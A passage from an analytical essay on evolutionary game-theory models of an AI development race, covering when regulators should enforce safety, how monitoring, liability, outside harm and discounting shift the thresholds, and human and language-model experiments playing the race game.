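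Very heavy monitoring also removes the dilemma, but it does so by making unsafe work unprofitable for everyone. With the usual costs, once the detection probability passes 0.71, developers are better off if all are safe, whatever the disaster risk. At low disaster risks, they still earn less than they would without monitoring. If the risk is 0.1, two unmonitored unsafe developers can each expect to earn 1.8, while two safe developers earn 1 each.

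The paper reports that an intermediate level of monitoring is best for developers when the disaster risk is high. Some monitoring helps to keep unsafe developers from taking over an Always Safe population. Beyond a certain point, more monitoring deters little additional unsafe work but still reduces the income from the unsafe work that remains. It also catches Conditionally Safe developers when they retaliate, which makes retaliation less profitable. The effect is tiny. At a disaster risk of 0.6, the average payoff with no monitoring is within 1 per cent of the highest average payoff at any level of monitoring.

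These results all assume that customers forgive a developer after one round. A penalty lasting many rounds makes no difference in a short race, but in a long race it has the same effect as certain detection if it covers a significant part of the race. An unsafe developer's income then falls towards zero, and a safe rival's rises towards b − c, which is 3 with the usual numbers.

The chance of discovery in any one round can then be small. By the supplement's formula, if that chance is 1 per cent and the penalty lasts 1,000 rounds, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns about a tenth of what it would earn under a one-round penalty.

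Even a slightly longer penalty can overturn the advice to promote risk. Suppose that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a developer caught working unsafely loses its sales for that round and the next. Two unsafe developers would then expect about 0.9 each instead of 1.2, which is less than the 1 they would earn by working safely, so a regulator would have no dilemma to correct. A company with a damaged reputation seldom wins back its customers at once, so users of the model should estimate the length of the penalty before recommending less monitoring.

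### How much is at stake

Changes in safety behaviour affect developers' average payoff much less in a long race than in a short one. In the worked short race, enforcing safety at a disaster risk of 0.6 raises the average payoff by 20.4 per round, while mistakenly enforcing it at a risk of 0.1 lowers the payoff by 17.9. In the long race with a risk of 0.4 and detection at 0.1, if every developer worked unsafely, the average payoff would be 0.16 above its long-run level. With the usual costs and speed, this gain is at most about 0.5 for any combination of risk and detection in the reversed dilemma zone.

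Part of this contrast comes from scale, since the short race includes a prize worth 100 per round and the long one has only a market worth 4. Small amounts also add up over a million rounds. Relative to developers' income, the gap is narrower but still clear. Enforcing safety in the short race raises their income by 67 per cent, whereas universal risk-taking in the long race raises it by about 16 per cent. At least in these two examples, a regulator who is unsure whether a race is short or long therefore has more to lose by neglecting a short-race dilemma than by neglecting a reversed dilemma in a long race.

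### More developers, and better-connected ones

With N developers in a long race, each safe developer earns b/N − c when all are safe. Each unsafe one earns (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo)b/N when all are unsafe, given the paper's assumption that an investigation exposes either all unsafe developers or none. The collective threshold becomes

p_r > 1 − (b − Nc)/((1 − p_fo)b).

Safe work can be better for developers only if b exceeds Nc, because the developers share a market of fixed size but each pays the full cost of safety. With b = 4 and c = 1, four safe developers earn nothing. The paper uses b = 6 for its larger groups, which leaves five safe developers with 0.2 each.

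The Conditionally Safe threshold is the collective threshold divided by N. In a group, a Conditionally Safe developer works safely only if everyone did so in the previous round, so a single unsafe member causes all the Conditionally Safe developers to work unsafely in the next round. The next table uses b = 6, c = 1, s = 1.5 and a detection probability of 0.1.

| Developers in the race | Collective threshold | Selection threshold, Conditionally Safe | Selection threshold, Always Safe |
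|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

When the number of developers rises from two to five, the innovation zone, below the lowest threshold, stays about the same size, but the reversed dilemma zone expands from risks between 0.13 and 0.26 to risks between 0.16 and 0.81. More developers strengthen the case for enforcing safety in a short race, but in a long race they strengthen the case for promoting risk, according to the published formulas.

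That second conclusion again assumes that retaliators don't bear the disaster risk. If they do, the Conditionally Safe threshold equals the collective one for any number of developers, and the Always Safe threshold in the table is higher still. The expansion also assumes that the market doesn't grow when more developers enter it. If each new developer brought its own customers, b would rise with N and developers could still afford to work safely.

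Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated industries with only Always Safe and Always Unsafe developers. Giving every developer the same number of rivals made little difference in long races, as in short ones. When a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few, unsafe work became more common at the low disaster risks where it benefits developers, so a regulator would seldom need to encourage it. But unsafe work also sometimes persisted at higher risks, where developers would have earned more by being safe.

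They also forced the best-connected developers to work safely, whatever their earnings. In long races with a detection probability of 0.6, one such developer in a population of 1,000 was usually enough to make the whole population safe. This left developers better off when the disaster risk was 0.3 but worse off when it was 0.1, because at the lower risk two unsafe developers would have earned 1.15 each, while two safe ones earned 1 each.

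## Assumptions that change the verdict

In the innovation zone of a short race, a safety mandate lowers developer welfare because developers earn more when all of them cut corners. That result depends on counting earnings per round instead of per race and averaging them over the developers alone, as *To Regulate or Not* does. Changing either choice can make a harmful mandate helpful. The recalculations below use the paper's payoff formulas with other measures and do not appear in the paper.

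### Earnings per round or per race

Two unsafe developers who tie get half of the prize each, as two safe ones do. Measured per round, each half is worth s times as much to the unsafe developers, because they finish s times as fast.

Unsafe developers can expect to win more than safe ones if they can enter an identical race as soon as the last one ends and recover fully from every disaster. Suppose a race takes three years with safe work and two with unsafe work. In 30 years, two safe developers complete ten races and win the equivalent of five prizes each. Two unsafe developers complete fifteen races and, with a disaster risk of 0.2 in each, expect six prizes each. If the first disaster put an unsafe developer out of business, it would expect only about 1.9 prizes, assuming it split each prize it survived to collect.

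Few prizes come round again like that. The model is about supremacy in a whole domain, which a developer presumably wins once or at long intervals. For a one-off race, total earnings seem the more natural measure, and Fernández Domingos and Han use them in their experiment. If we leave out round income, as before, two safe developers earn more in total than two unsafe ones when

B/2 > (1 − p_r)B/2,

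which is true at any disaster risk above zero. The risk-dominance test becomes

B/2 > (1 − p_r)(B + B/2),

or p_r > 2/3. With s = 1.5, the collective threshold therefore falls from 0.33 to 0, and the selection threshold from 0.78 to 0.67. Speed has dropped out of both formulas. It still decides who wins, but finishing early has no value of its own.

The innovation zone vanishes when income is measured in total rather than per round. In the worked race with a disaster risk of 0.1, a mandate lowers developers' income per round by about a quarter. But it raises their expected total income by 11 per cent, from 4,590 each when both are unsafe to 5,100 each when both are safe.

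In a long race the per-round measure is easier to defend, because most of the income arrives round by round. Adding up income only as far as the finish would penalise a developer for finishing early, because it would ignore what the developer earns after winning. With a detection probability of 0.1, that method would artificially lower the collective threshold from 0.49 to 0.24.

### How much an earlier finish is worth

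Counting totals goes too far in the other direction, since most people would rather have a prize in two years than in three. The usual way to allow for this is discounting, which reduces a payment's value by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. If i is the annual discount rate and unsafe work saves Δ years, the collective threshold for a one-off prize becomes

p_r > 1 − (1 + i)^(−Δ).

The selection threshold is 1 − (1 + i)^(−Δ)/3. With i = 5 per cent and s = 1.5, the results are:

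| How the prize counts | Collective threshold | Selection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Per round, as in the 2020 paper | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Total, no discounting | 0 | 0.67 |
| Discounted, two years instead of three | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Discounted, 20 years instead of 30 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

With discounting, the acceptable disaster risk depends on the number of years saved, whereas in the 2020 paper it depends only on the ratio of speeds. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, finishing one year early justifies a disaster risk of about 5 per cent, and finishing ten years early justifies about 39 per cent. To justify the paper's one-third risk in the three-year race, developers would have to discount the future at 50 per cent a year. A start-up about to run out of money might do that, but it would be an odd rate for a regulator. At 5 per cent, unsafe work would have to save about 8.3 years to justify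 the same risk, which means a race that takes safe developers about 25 years.

Discounting nearly eliminates the innovation zone for races that are close to the finish in calendar time, but not everywhere, because a race of 25 years can still be short in the model's sense if the prize is large enough. The authors want regulators to look first at the sprints that are close to the finish, where the delay from a mandate reduces developers' payoffs less than the published thresholds imply.

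### A disaster that also hits the rival

In the main model, a disaster harms only the developer that worked unsafely. *To Regulate or Not* relaxes this assumption in its supplement and reports that its conclusions still hold. There, a disaster also takes a fraction γ of a safe rival's earnings, so a safe developer's payoff against an unsafe one is multiplied by 1 − γp_r. Setting γ = 0 gives the original model, while at γ = 1 the safe developer also loses everything in a disaster.

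In a short race, full sharing could hardly have made much difference, because a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one gets no prize and has only its round income to lose. That income is 1.8 in the worked race, and it falls to 0.72 with a disaster risk of 0.6 and full sharing (γ = 1). The other payoffs in the comparison lie between 30 and 61. Full sharing raises the Always Safe selection threshold only from 0.768 to 0.774. It doesn't change the collective threshold, because no safe developer faces an unsafe rival when everyone behaves alike.

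The test also leaves out the case in which sharing the risk would matter most, when both developers work unsafely. It assumes that each then bears only its own disaster risk. If instead a disaster at either company ruins both, and the two risks are independent, two unsafe developers keep their prize with probability (1 − p_r)², and the collective threshold becomes 1 − 1/√s. For s = 1.5, it drops from 0.33 to 0.18, while the selection threshold drops from 0.78 to 0.71. With five developers, any one of whom could ruin them all, the collective threshold would be 0.08. A disaster shared by all developers would therefore shrink the innovation zone a good deal, even with payoffs counted per round.

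In long races, the supplement finds that unsafe work spreads more when safe rivals share more of the damage. Safe developers lose income, which makes their strategy less worth copying, while an unsafe developer's payoff stays the same. With detection at 0.1, full sharing raises the selection threshold for Always Safe from 0.56 to 0.70. The Conditionally Safe threshold rises to the collective one, as it does when retaliators bear the disaster risk themselves.

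The paper presents this as an improvement. The collective threshold stays at 0.49, so below that risk the extra unsafe work raises the developers' average payoff, and the reversed dilemma disappears without a regulator. For anyone worried about the disasters themselves, the same result is a reason to worry about liability, because carelessness spreads more easily when careful companies share the harm from careless companies' accidents, for example through lost public trust. The paper's discussion makes a similar point, that holding unsafe developers responsible for bad outcomes keeps unsafe behaviour limited, at least in long races.

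### Harm to people outside the race

Sharing a disaster among competitors still leaves out the public. To include it, suppose that each disaster costs outsiders d times what a safe developer earns, in the same per-round units. Unsafe work by everyone then brings an expected outside loss of p_r·d for each developer, measured in safe payoffs. Safety is better overall when

1 > (1 − p_r)s − p_r·d,

and so when

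p_r > (s − 1)/(s + d).

| Harm to outsiders (d) | Risk above which safety is better for all, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.005 |

An unsafe race takes fewer rounds, and the paper spreads the prize over those rounds. If each disaster's harm is spread the same way, the threshold for d = 10 is even lower, at 0.03.

A disaster could bring d to 10 without ending the world. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that figure, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost a trillion dollars, ten times the return of a safe developer whose half of the prize was $100 billion. For catastrophes that threaten everyone, d would be far larger. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's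 economic output per head.

The selection threshold stays at 0.78, because developers copy whoever earns more and the public's losses don't appear in anybody's earnings. With d = 10, a mandate therefore helps at disaster risks from 0.04 to 0.78. At a disaster risk of 0.1 in the worked race, a mandate still lowers each developer's earnings by 17.9 per round, but it spares outsiders an expected loss of 51.

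Making developers pay for the damage would change their behaviour as well. If an unsafe developer had to compensate outsiders in full, the selection threshold for d = 10 would fall to

(3s − 1)/(3s + 2d) = 0.14.

Safe work would then spread by imitation across most of the old dilemma zone. But a company that has just lost everything can hardly pay ten times what a safe competitor earns, so liability would have to rely on insurance or payments collected before the disaster.

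The advice to promote risk in long races is even more sensitive to outside harm. With detection at 0.1, once a disaster's harm to outsiders reaches about twice a safe developer's income, the collective threshold falls to the Conditionally Safe selection threshold of 0.25, and the reversed dilemma between those two strategies disappears. In the better-founded case, with detection at 0.5, the dilemma remains for d = 10 only at disaster risks below about 0.04.

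### What the public gains from speed

Outsiders can benefit from a new technology as well as suffer from it. A medicine that reaches the market two years early helps patients who would otherwise have gone without, and a calculation that includes the public's losses ought to include this too. Suppose that users gain u times as much as the developers do from a successful product, and gain it sooner if the work is unsafe. The threshold becomes

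p_r > (s − 1)(1 + u)/(s(1 + u) + d).

If u and d are both 10, the threshold is 0.21, compared with 0.04 when only harm is counted. The threshold depends on the size of the harm relative to the combined benefit for users and developers. Under this formula, users' gains can never raise it above the original 0.33, because time per round enters their gains in the same way as it enters the developers' gains.

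Some people would value speed much more highly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to build AI that far exceeds human abilities, compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, it finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This conclusion depends on how much longer and better their lives would be if the technology worked. It also depends on leaving out future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct and would get the technology anyway if humanity survived.

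Even on that view, the acceptable risk depends on the length of the delay. Suppose 1 per cent of people die each year from conditions that the technology could cure. One person in a hundred would then die during a one-year delay, so avoiding it would justify about a 1 per cent risk of killing everybody. Avoiding a ten-year delay would justify a risk of nearly 10 per cent. Longer lives after the cure would increase the loss from both outcomes, so they don't by themselves alter this comparison. A delay that stopped the technology from arriving at all could alter it. In the working paper, the best course for many of the values tested is to move quickly to a capable system and then pause briefly.

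Safe work may also fail, a possibility that the 2020 model excludes. Let p_s be the disaster risk that remains after a developer has taken every precaution, and let p_r be the total risk of unsafe work. The collective threshold for developers becomes 1 − (1 − p_s)/s. If safe work fails one time in ten, this threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.40 and the selection threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.80. When outside harm is included, with d = 10 and p_s = 0.1, safety is better overall once p_r exceeds 0.14, so the precautions have to remove only about four percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. If they remove less, requiring them delays the product for too little protection. A regulator therefore needs to know how much risk the required tests prevent, as well as how high the total risk is.

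### Limits that the authors concede

Two assumptions about the race itself also affect the thresholds, and *To Regulate or Not* names both as work for later models. One is that unsafe work never lengthens the race. If several companies are caught cutting corners, customers or governments may lose trust, and everyone may take longer to reach the final goal. If this adds 20 per cent to the rounds an unsafe developer needs, its speed advantage falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the collective threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If it adds 50 per cent, unsafe developers reach the goal no sooner than safe ones, and the innovation zone disappears.

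An unsafe developer might still win such a race if the lost trust delays the whole industry, because the safe developer would then stay behind. The selection threshold would be 0.67, so the dilemma zone would cover every risk from zero to two thirds. These thresholds match those for total earnings because in both calculations speed wins the prize without making it more valuable.

The model also treats each goal as a single race, but according to the paper, artificial general intelligence would need solutions to several subproblems, each with its own time scale. Suppose there were five stages in sequence, with a disaster risk of 0.1 in each and one prize at the end. A regulator who examined any one stage would place it in the innovation zone. But a developer that worked unsafely throughout would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one disaster, which belongs in the dilemma zone if any disaster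 forfeits the prize. Some stages might also be long races with good income along the way, in which case the strategy that spreads in one stage could be wrong for the next.

### Whether a shorter race is more dangerous

In the 2020 model, a short race is dangerous only because it makes unsafe work more common. A developer that works unsafely for 67 rounds faces the same risk of disaster as one that does so for 667,000. If each unsafe round carried a fixed risk instead, the total risk would grow with the length of the race. A 1 per cent chance of disaster in each unsafe round adds up to 49 per cent over 67 rounds, and to almost certain disaster over 667.

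Several recent models of AI development assume a catastrophe that would harm every competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with ordinary research, where safety testing leads at worst to a delay, a lost investment or some damage to a company's reputation. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, while investing in safety lowers the probability of "doom" but delays arrival.

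Their answer depends on why the race is short. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and the risk of doom rises. Giving every firm more resources also brings the technology forward, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, explains that with fewer firms the extra resources may improve safety, because developers can put more into safety while also progressing faster. A race can therefore become both shorter and safer, which is impossible in the 2020 model, where speed comes only from skipping safety.

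Above the critical number, firms race even though their expected payoff is negative. Dziuda's explanation is that a firm suffers from doom whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. In an invented example, winning is worth 100 to a firm, doom is worth −200, and its rivals will create a 40 per cent risk of doom even if it stays out. Staying out gives it an expected payoff of −80. If it joins, the risk rises to 45 per cent and it has a one in three chance of winning if doom is avoided, so its expected payoff is about −72. Joining is therefore better than staying out, though the firm would have been at zero with no race.

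Fear of disaster deters much less here than in the 2020 model, where a careful developer escapes the harm and a high enough risk makes careful work spread. In a crowded field with a shared catastrophe, a regulator can't assume that great danger will lead firms to comply on their own. The strength of the deterrent depends on what a losing firm would keep if there were no disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the earlier race model by Armstrong and colleagues, gives two reasons why firms might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster: coming first may not bring a very large advantage, and a disaster may damage the wider economy they depend on.

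*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Each gains from arriving early, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the business of all three. If they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs borrowed from a scenario, not estimates, so the main result is how much the laboratories themselves would want to slow down.

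They would want to because they lose so little by waiting. Gan discounts at 3 per cent a year, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard by just 0.25 percentage points. The racing laboratories will wait a month only for a reduction of 8.3 points, 7.5 of which come from the contest for the prize. By the measure used in *To Regulate or Not*, finishing 3.8 times as fast with a 25 per cent chance of survival would score 0.96, and the slow path with a 94 per cent chance would score 0.94. With Gan's discounting, the slow path is worth more than three times as much as the fast one.

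Gan also separates a safety requirement from a speed limit, which the 2020 model can't do because it defines safe work as slow. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent, reduces the risk under racing from 75 to about 54 per cent. The laboratories respond to the lower danger by putting more into research. If they also agreed on a common pace, the risk would be about 4 per cent.

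A shorter race is more dangerous in these calculations because safety research continues while capability research slows. Part of the hazard in Gan's model comes from having a powerful system in use at all, and each extra month adds to it. If nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime, slower development would instead raise the risk of catastrophe at every pace in the model. Gan's payoffs also omit consumers and outsiders, so the 69 months are best for the laboratories but not necessarily for society.

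In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the danger depend on the gap between capability and safety rather than the time to a finish line. Two firms choose their speed continuously, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Racing carries no risk until the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, after which a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

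For firms tied exactly at that level, keeping pace with safety is at least as profitable as racing forever when the hazard of racing is at least (1 − g) times the rate at which joint progress increases profits. For example, if safety advances at half the firms' top speed and racing together would raise profits by 10 per cent a year, a disaster hazard of 5 per cent a year is enough. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but permanent restraint from such a tie is not. Both can be equilibria at intermediate hazards, and only restraint is at high hazards.

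The three ranges resemble the zones of a short race, but firms in the middle range can hold back without a regulator if each expects the other to do so. This is easier when they discount the future less, and harder when they can hide new capabilities from each other until deployment. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses from a disaster, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

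## Tests with human players and language models

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment in which they paid people to play a version of the race. In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported on the same game played by language models.

### The human experiment

Each participant played a company competing online against one anonymous rival. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. They could see each other's last move, progress, earnings and risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

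Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The game had no detection of unsafe moves.

Before collecting data, the authors registered two main predictions. They expected people to work safely more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a participant's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe play. To measure that attitude, they asked each participant beforehand to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. They added the group with a 10 per cent maximum after seeing the first results, and they describe their analysis of how players reacted to each other as exploratory.

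Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds research participants, 340 finished the study. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

### Little response to the size of the risk

Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The published statistics are consistent with a true fall of perhaps five to seven percentage points between the two higher risks. Participants' choice of gamble was not significantly related to unsafe play, and those who chose riskier gambles were, if anything, slightly more careful in the race.

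The lack of response at 90 per cent lost participants many points. Two players who always worked safely could expect 59 points each, compared with 6.8 each for two who never did. A winner who worked unsafely as often as the average participant had about an even chance of losing everything.

The difference between the 10 per cent group and the other two is uncertain. One caption in the paper reverses its direction, but the averages and test statistics agree that unsafe play was more common at the lowest risk. The difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test, which treats the two players in a pair as independent even though they were reacting to each other. It is no longer significant once the analysis allows for the pairing and the players' backgrounds. The researchers suggest that the history of each race explains later choices better than the risk level does, but the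 difference is also insignificant in their simplest analysis, which leaves that history out.

The groups also played at different times and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the group facing a 10 per cent risk, but only 23 per cent of the group facing a 60 per cent risk. The paper adjusts for nationality, which helps, but a new experiment that randomly assigned people to one of the three risks, with all groups playing during the same weeks, would better isolate the effect of risk.

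### Reactions to the rival

The rival's previous move mattered more. The odds that a participant would work unsafely were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. Someone who would choose unsafe development half of the time after a safe move would therefore choose it about 70 per cent of the time after an unsafe one.

Some of this may reflect differences between pairs. If some pairs are more reckless than others, one player's unsafe moves will tend to follow the other's even if neither is reacting. The preregistered statistical model includes a separate general level of unsafe play for each pair. In that model, the increase in the odds for a player who had just worked safely is about 1.3 times, compared with 1.9 times in the equivalent model without separate levels. The smaller figure narrowly misses significance. A reaction to the rival still seems likely,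 since retaliation is common in other repeated games, but its size is uncertain.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, even though the paper's title refers to it. In the analysis that adds up the separate influences, players who were ahead worked unsafely slightly more often. The expected pattern appears when the effect of position can depend on the previous moves. If both players had just worked safely, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. If the player had just worked unsafely, the estimates instead link being ahead to more unsafe play.

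Comparing leaders with followers mixes the effect of being ahead with the habits that put players there, since unsafe moves help people get ahead in the first place. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that human winners worked unsafely 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

Participants whose first move was unsafe also tended to work unsafely later, although this link weakens when the analysis includes the rival's behaviour. All these factors together explain little of the variation in individual choices.

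### Starting unsafe, then copying

Many participants in the first groups opened with an unsafe move and then responded to their rival. None of the three strategies in *To Regulate or Not* does this, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move. They call it Conditionally Antisocial Safe, while *Humans Are More Diverse* uses the clearer name Conditional Unsafe.

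Against an Always Safe rival, a Conditional Unsafe player makes one unsafe move and then works safely because its rival does. It stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at little risk. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, it would average about 97 points under the experiment's rules, compared with 59 for a player who is safe throughout. Always Safe is therefore not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three risk levels.

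The opening move would be just as profitable in the 2020 model. In the worked example of a short race, one unsafe round out of about 100 would carry a disaster risk of less than 1 per cent and would raise a developer's payoff against an Always Safe rival from 51 to roughly 100 per round. Always Safe developers are secure in the model's compliance zone only because no developer in the model can play one unsafe round and then switch to playing safe.

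Conditionally Safe players defend themselves better. When one meets a Conditional Unsafe player, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns working unsafely. The Conditional Unsafe player, who starts unsafe, wins by half a step if the race ends after an odd number of rounds and ties if it ends after an even number. To win, that player has to run a substantial risk. In a population of Conditionally Safe players, who earn 59 each, a single Conditional Unsafe player would earn about 62 if the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but only 47 if it is 90 per cent.

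Two Conditionally Unsafe players never work safely, because each opens with an unsafe move and then copies the other. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, each expects 6.8 points. A Conditionally Safe player facing an Always Unsafe rival loses the race and so avoids the setback, and expects 16.6 points.

### Strong selection and a noisier fit

The evolutionary model with all four strategies makes these predictions when selection is strong:

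| Maximum disaster risk | Leading strategy in the model | Unsafe play in the model | Unsafe play by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | Conditional Unsafe | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | 2% | 56% |

The model mispredicts both the overall level of unsafe play and how it changes with risk. It predicts that unsafe play barely changes as the risk rises from 10 to 60 per cent, then falls sharply between 60 and 90 per cent. If participants responded to the risk at all, they did so only between 10 and 60 per cent.

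Fernández Domingos and Han obtain a better match with a much noisier version. They reduce the selection strength β from 2 to 0.01 and increase how often players try a random strategy from 2 to 5 per cent of the time. A player now copies another who has earned 50 points more with a probability of 0.62, instead of with certainty. The predicted rates move towards the middle and vary less with the risk, as the participants' rates did.

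This fit is weak evidence for the model, because any version with enough noise gives middling rates of unsafe moves. If payoffs had no influence and the four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be unsafe at every level of risk, and the participants' rates were not far from half. The authors also added a strategy that the first data had suggested, then chose the selection strength to suit the three results they were explaining. The fit does show that payoffs influenced people far less than the strong-selection model assumes.

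The experiment could hardly have tested imitation, because each participant played only one race against one rival and could not see which strategies were earning most elsewhere and adopt them in the next race. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, warn against matching average behaviour in an experiment to a simulation without also comparing how players change their behaviour. In particular, they doubt that models in which players very rarely experiment, like the one in *To Regulate or Not*, give meaningful predictions for experiments.

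People seem to copy success when they can see it. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), 144 participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours each. Some could see their neighbours' earnings, and others could see only their moves. Those who saw earnings tended to imitate more successful neighbours, especially when the difference in earnings was large. Overall cooperation was about the same in both groups, so the imitation could not have been detected from the averages alone. Earlier experiments on imitation had given mixed results. A similar comparison in the race game, with many races per person and the earnings of other pairs on display, would test the evolutionary model much more directly.

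### The untested claim about race length

The race in the experiment was only moderately short, with a prize worth about 11 points per round compared with a market income of 4. Chance alone determined when the race ended, so unsafe players didn't finish sooner.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that two safe players earn more in total than two unsafe ones once the maximum risk exceeds 0.13. With the same payoffs, selection favours Always Safe above a maximum risk of about 0.66. In the original model, the 10 per cent group therefore falls just inside the innovation zone, the 60 per cent group in the dilemma zone and the 90 per cent group in the compliance zone. Participants in the last two groups played in much the same way, although in the model only the dilemma zone needs a rule.

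All three groups played races of the same expected length for the same prize. The experiment therefore did not test the 2020 paper's central claim, that safe behaviour spreads more easily in long races than in short ones, and nobody appears to have tested that claim on people.

A test could be short, because the regimes depend on the prize per round, not on the number of rounds. An experimenter could fix the maximum risk at 50 per cent and give one group a prize of 100 points and another a prize of 4. With the payoffs of this experiment, imitation would favour Conditionally Safe over Always Unsafe above a risk of about 59 per cent for the first group and 35 per cent for the second. The model would therefore predict mostly unsafe play for the large prize and mostly safe play for the small one. People might not respond to this difference in prize, since they responded little to a change in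 risk from 60 to 90 per cent.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares 340 of the human players with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model supplied 60 players, who raced against copies of the same model. Before every move, the model received a written description of the race's current state and previous moves.

Over the first five rounds, people worked unsafely 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22 and 33 per cent. For five of the models, the study also gives the rate at each level of risk:

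| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded to the risk more than people did, and the OpenAI models hardly responded at all. Claude Opus 5 worked unsafely in almost every round when the risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. Its average of 33 per cent unsafe rounds implies that it was almost always safe at 60 per cent too. If so, it switched to safe work at a risk below 60 per cent, whereas the evolutionary model switches above 60 per cent, and at each risk it made the choice that earns two players more if both make it. The study doesn't establish whether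 the model worked this out.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, with 54 per cent, but its choices followed a different pattern. The study trained a statistical program to predict each population's next move from the state of the race, and measured how much the program relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the weight for people, but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, with 51 per cent, but it worked unsafely less than half as often as they did.

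People also differed more from one another. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns, though about 13 per cent of the players fitted none of them. Human players appeared in all eleven, whereas all of Claude Opus 5's players fell into two and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's into three. GPT-5.4-nano's players were less uniform, and about half fitted no pattern. Sixty copies of one model can be much less varied than 60 people, so a simulated industry that uses a single model may leave out the unusual developer who starts cutting corners.

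### Does the model follow the race?

A language model can answer "safe" or "unsafe" without knowing who is ahead. The researchers therefore tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 41 questions about the game, asked in several ways to give 685 answers:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53% |
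| Working out the current state from past moves | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

Overall accuracy rose from 52 to 76 per cent when the questions included a verified calculation. The model could evidently follow the rules but not do the calculation itself.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not one of the seven models compared with people, and the study reports no such audit of those seven. Those models are newer and the arithmetic is easy, so some of them may follow the race correctly. The audit mainly shows why researchers need to check whether a model can follow the race. A simulation with the small model would have produced valid moves and a plausible rate of unsafe play, without any sign that the model was not tracking the score correctly.

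Its moves also depended on details that should be irrelevant. The researchers retold the game through different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story altered the rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points when P stood for safe, but had no effect when Q did. The model failed the comprehension test for this version too, so we can't treat its moves as a considered response to the stories.

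### Stand-ins for developers

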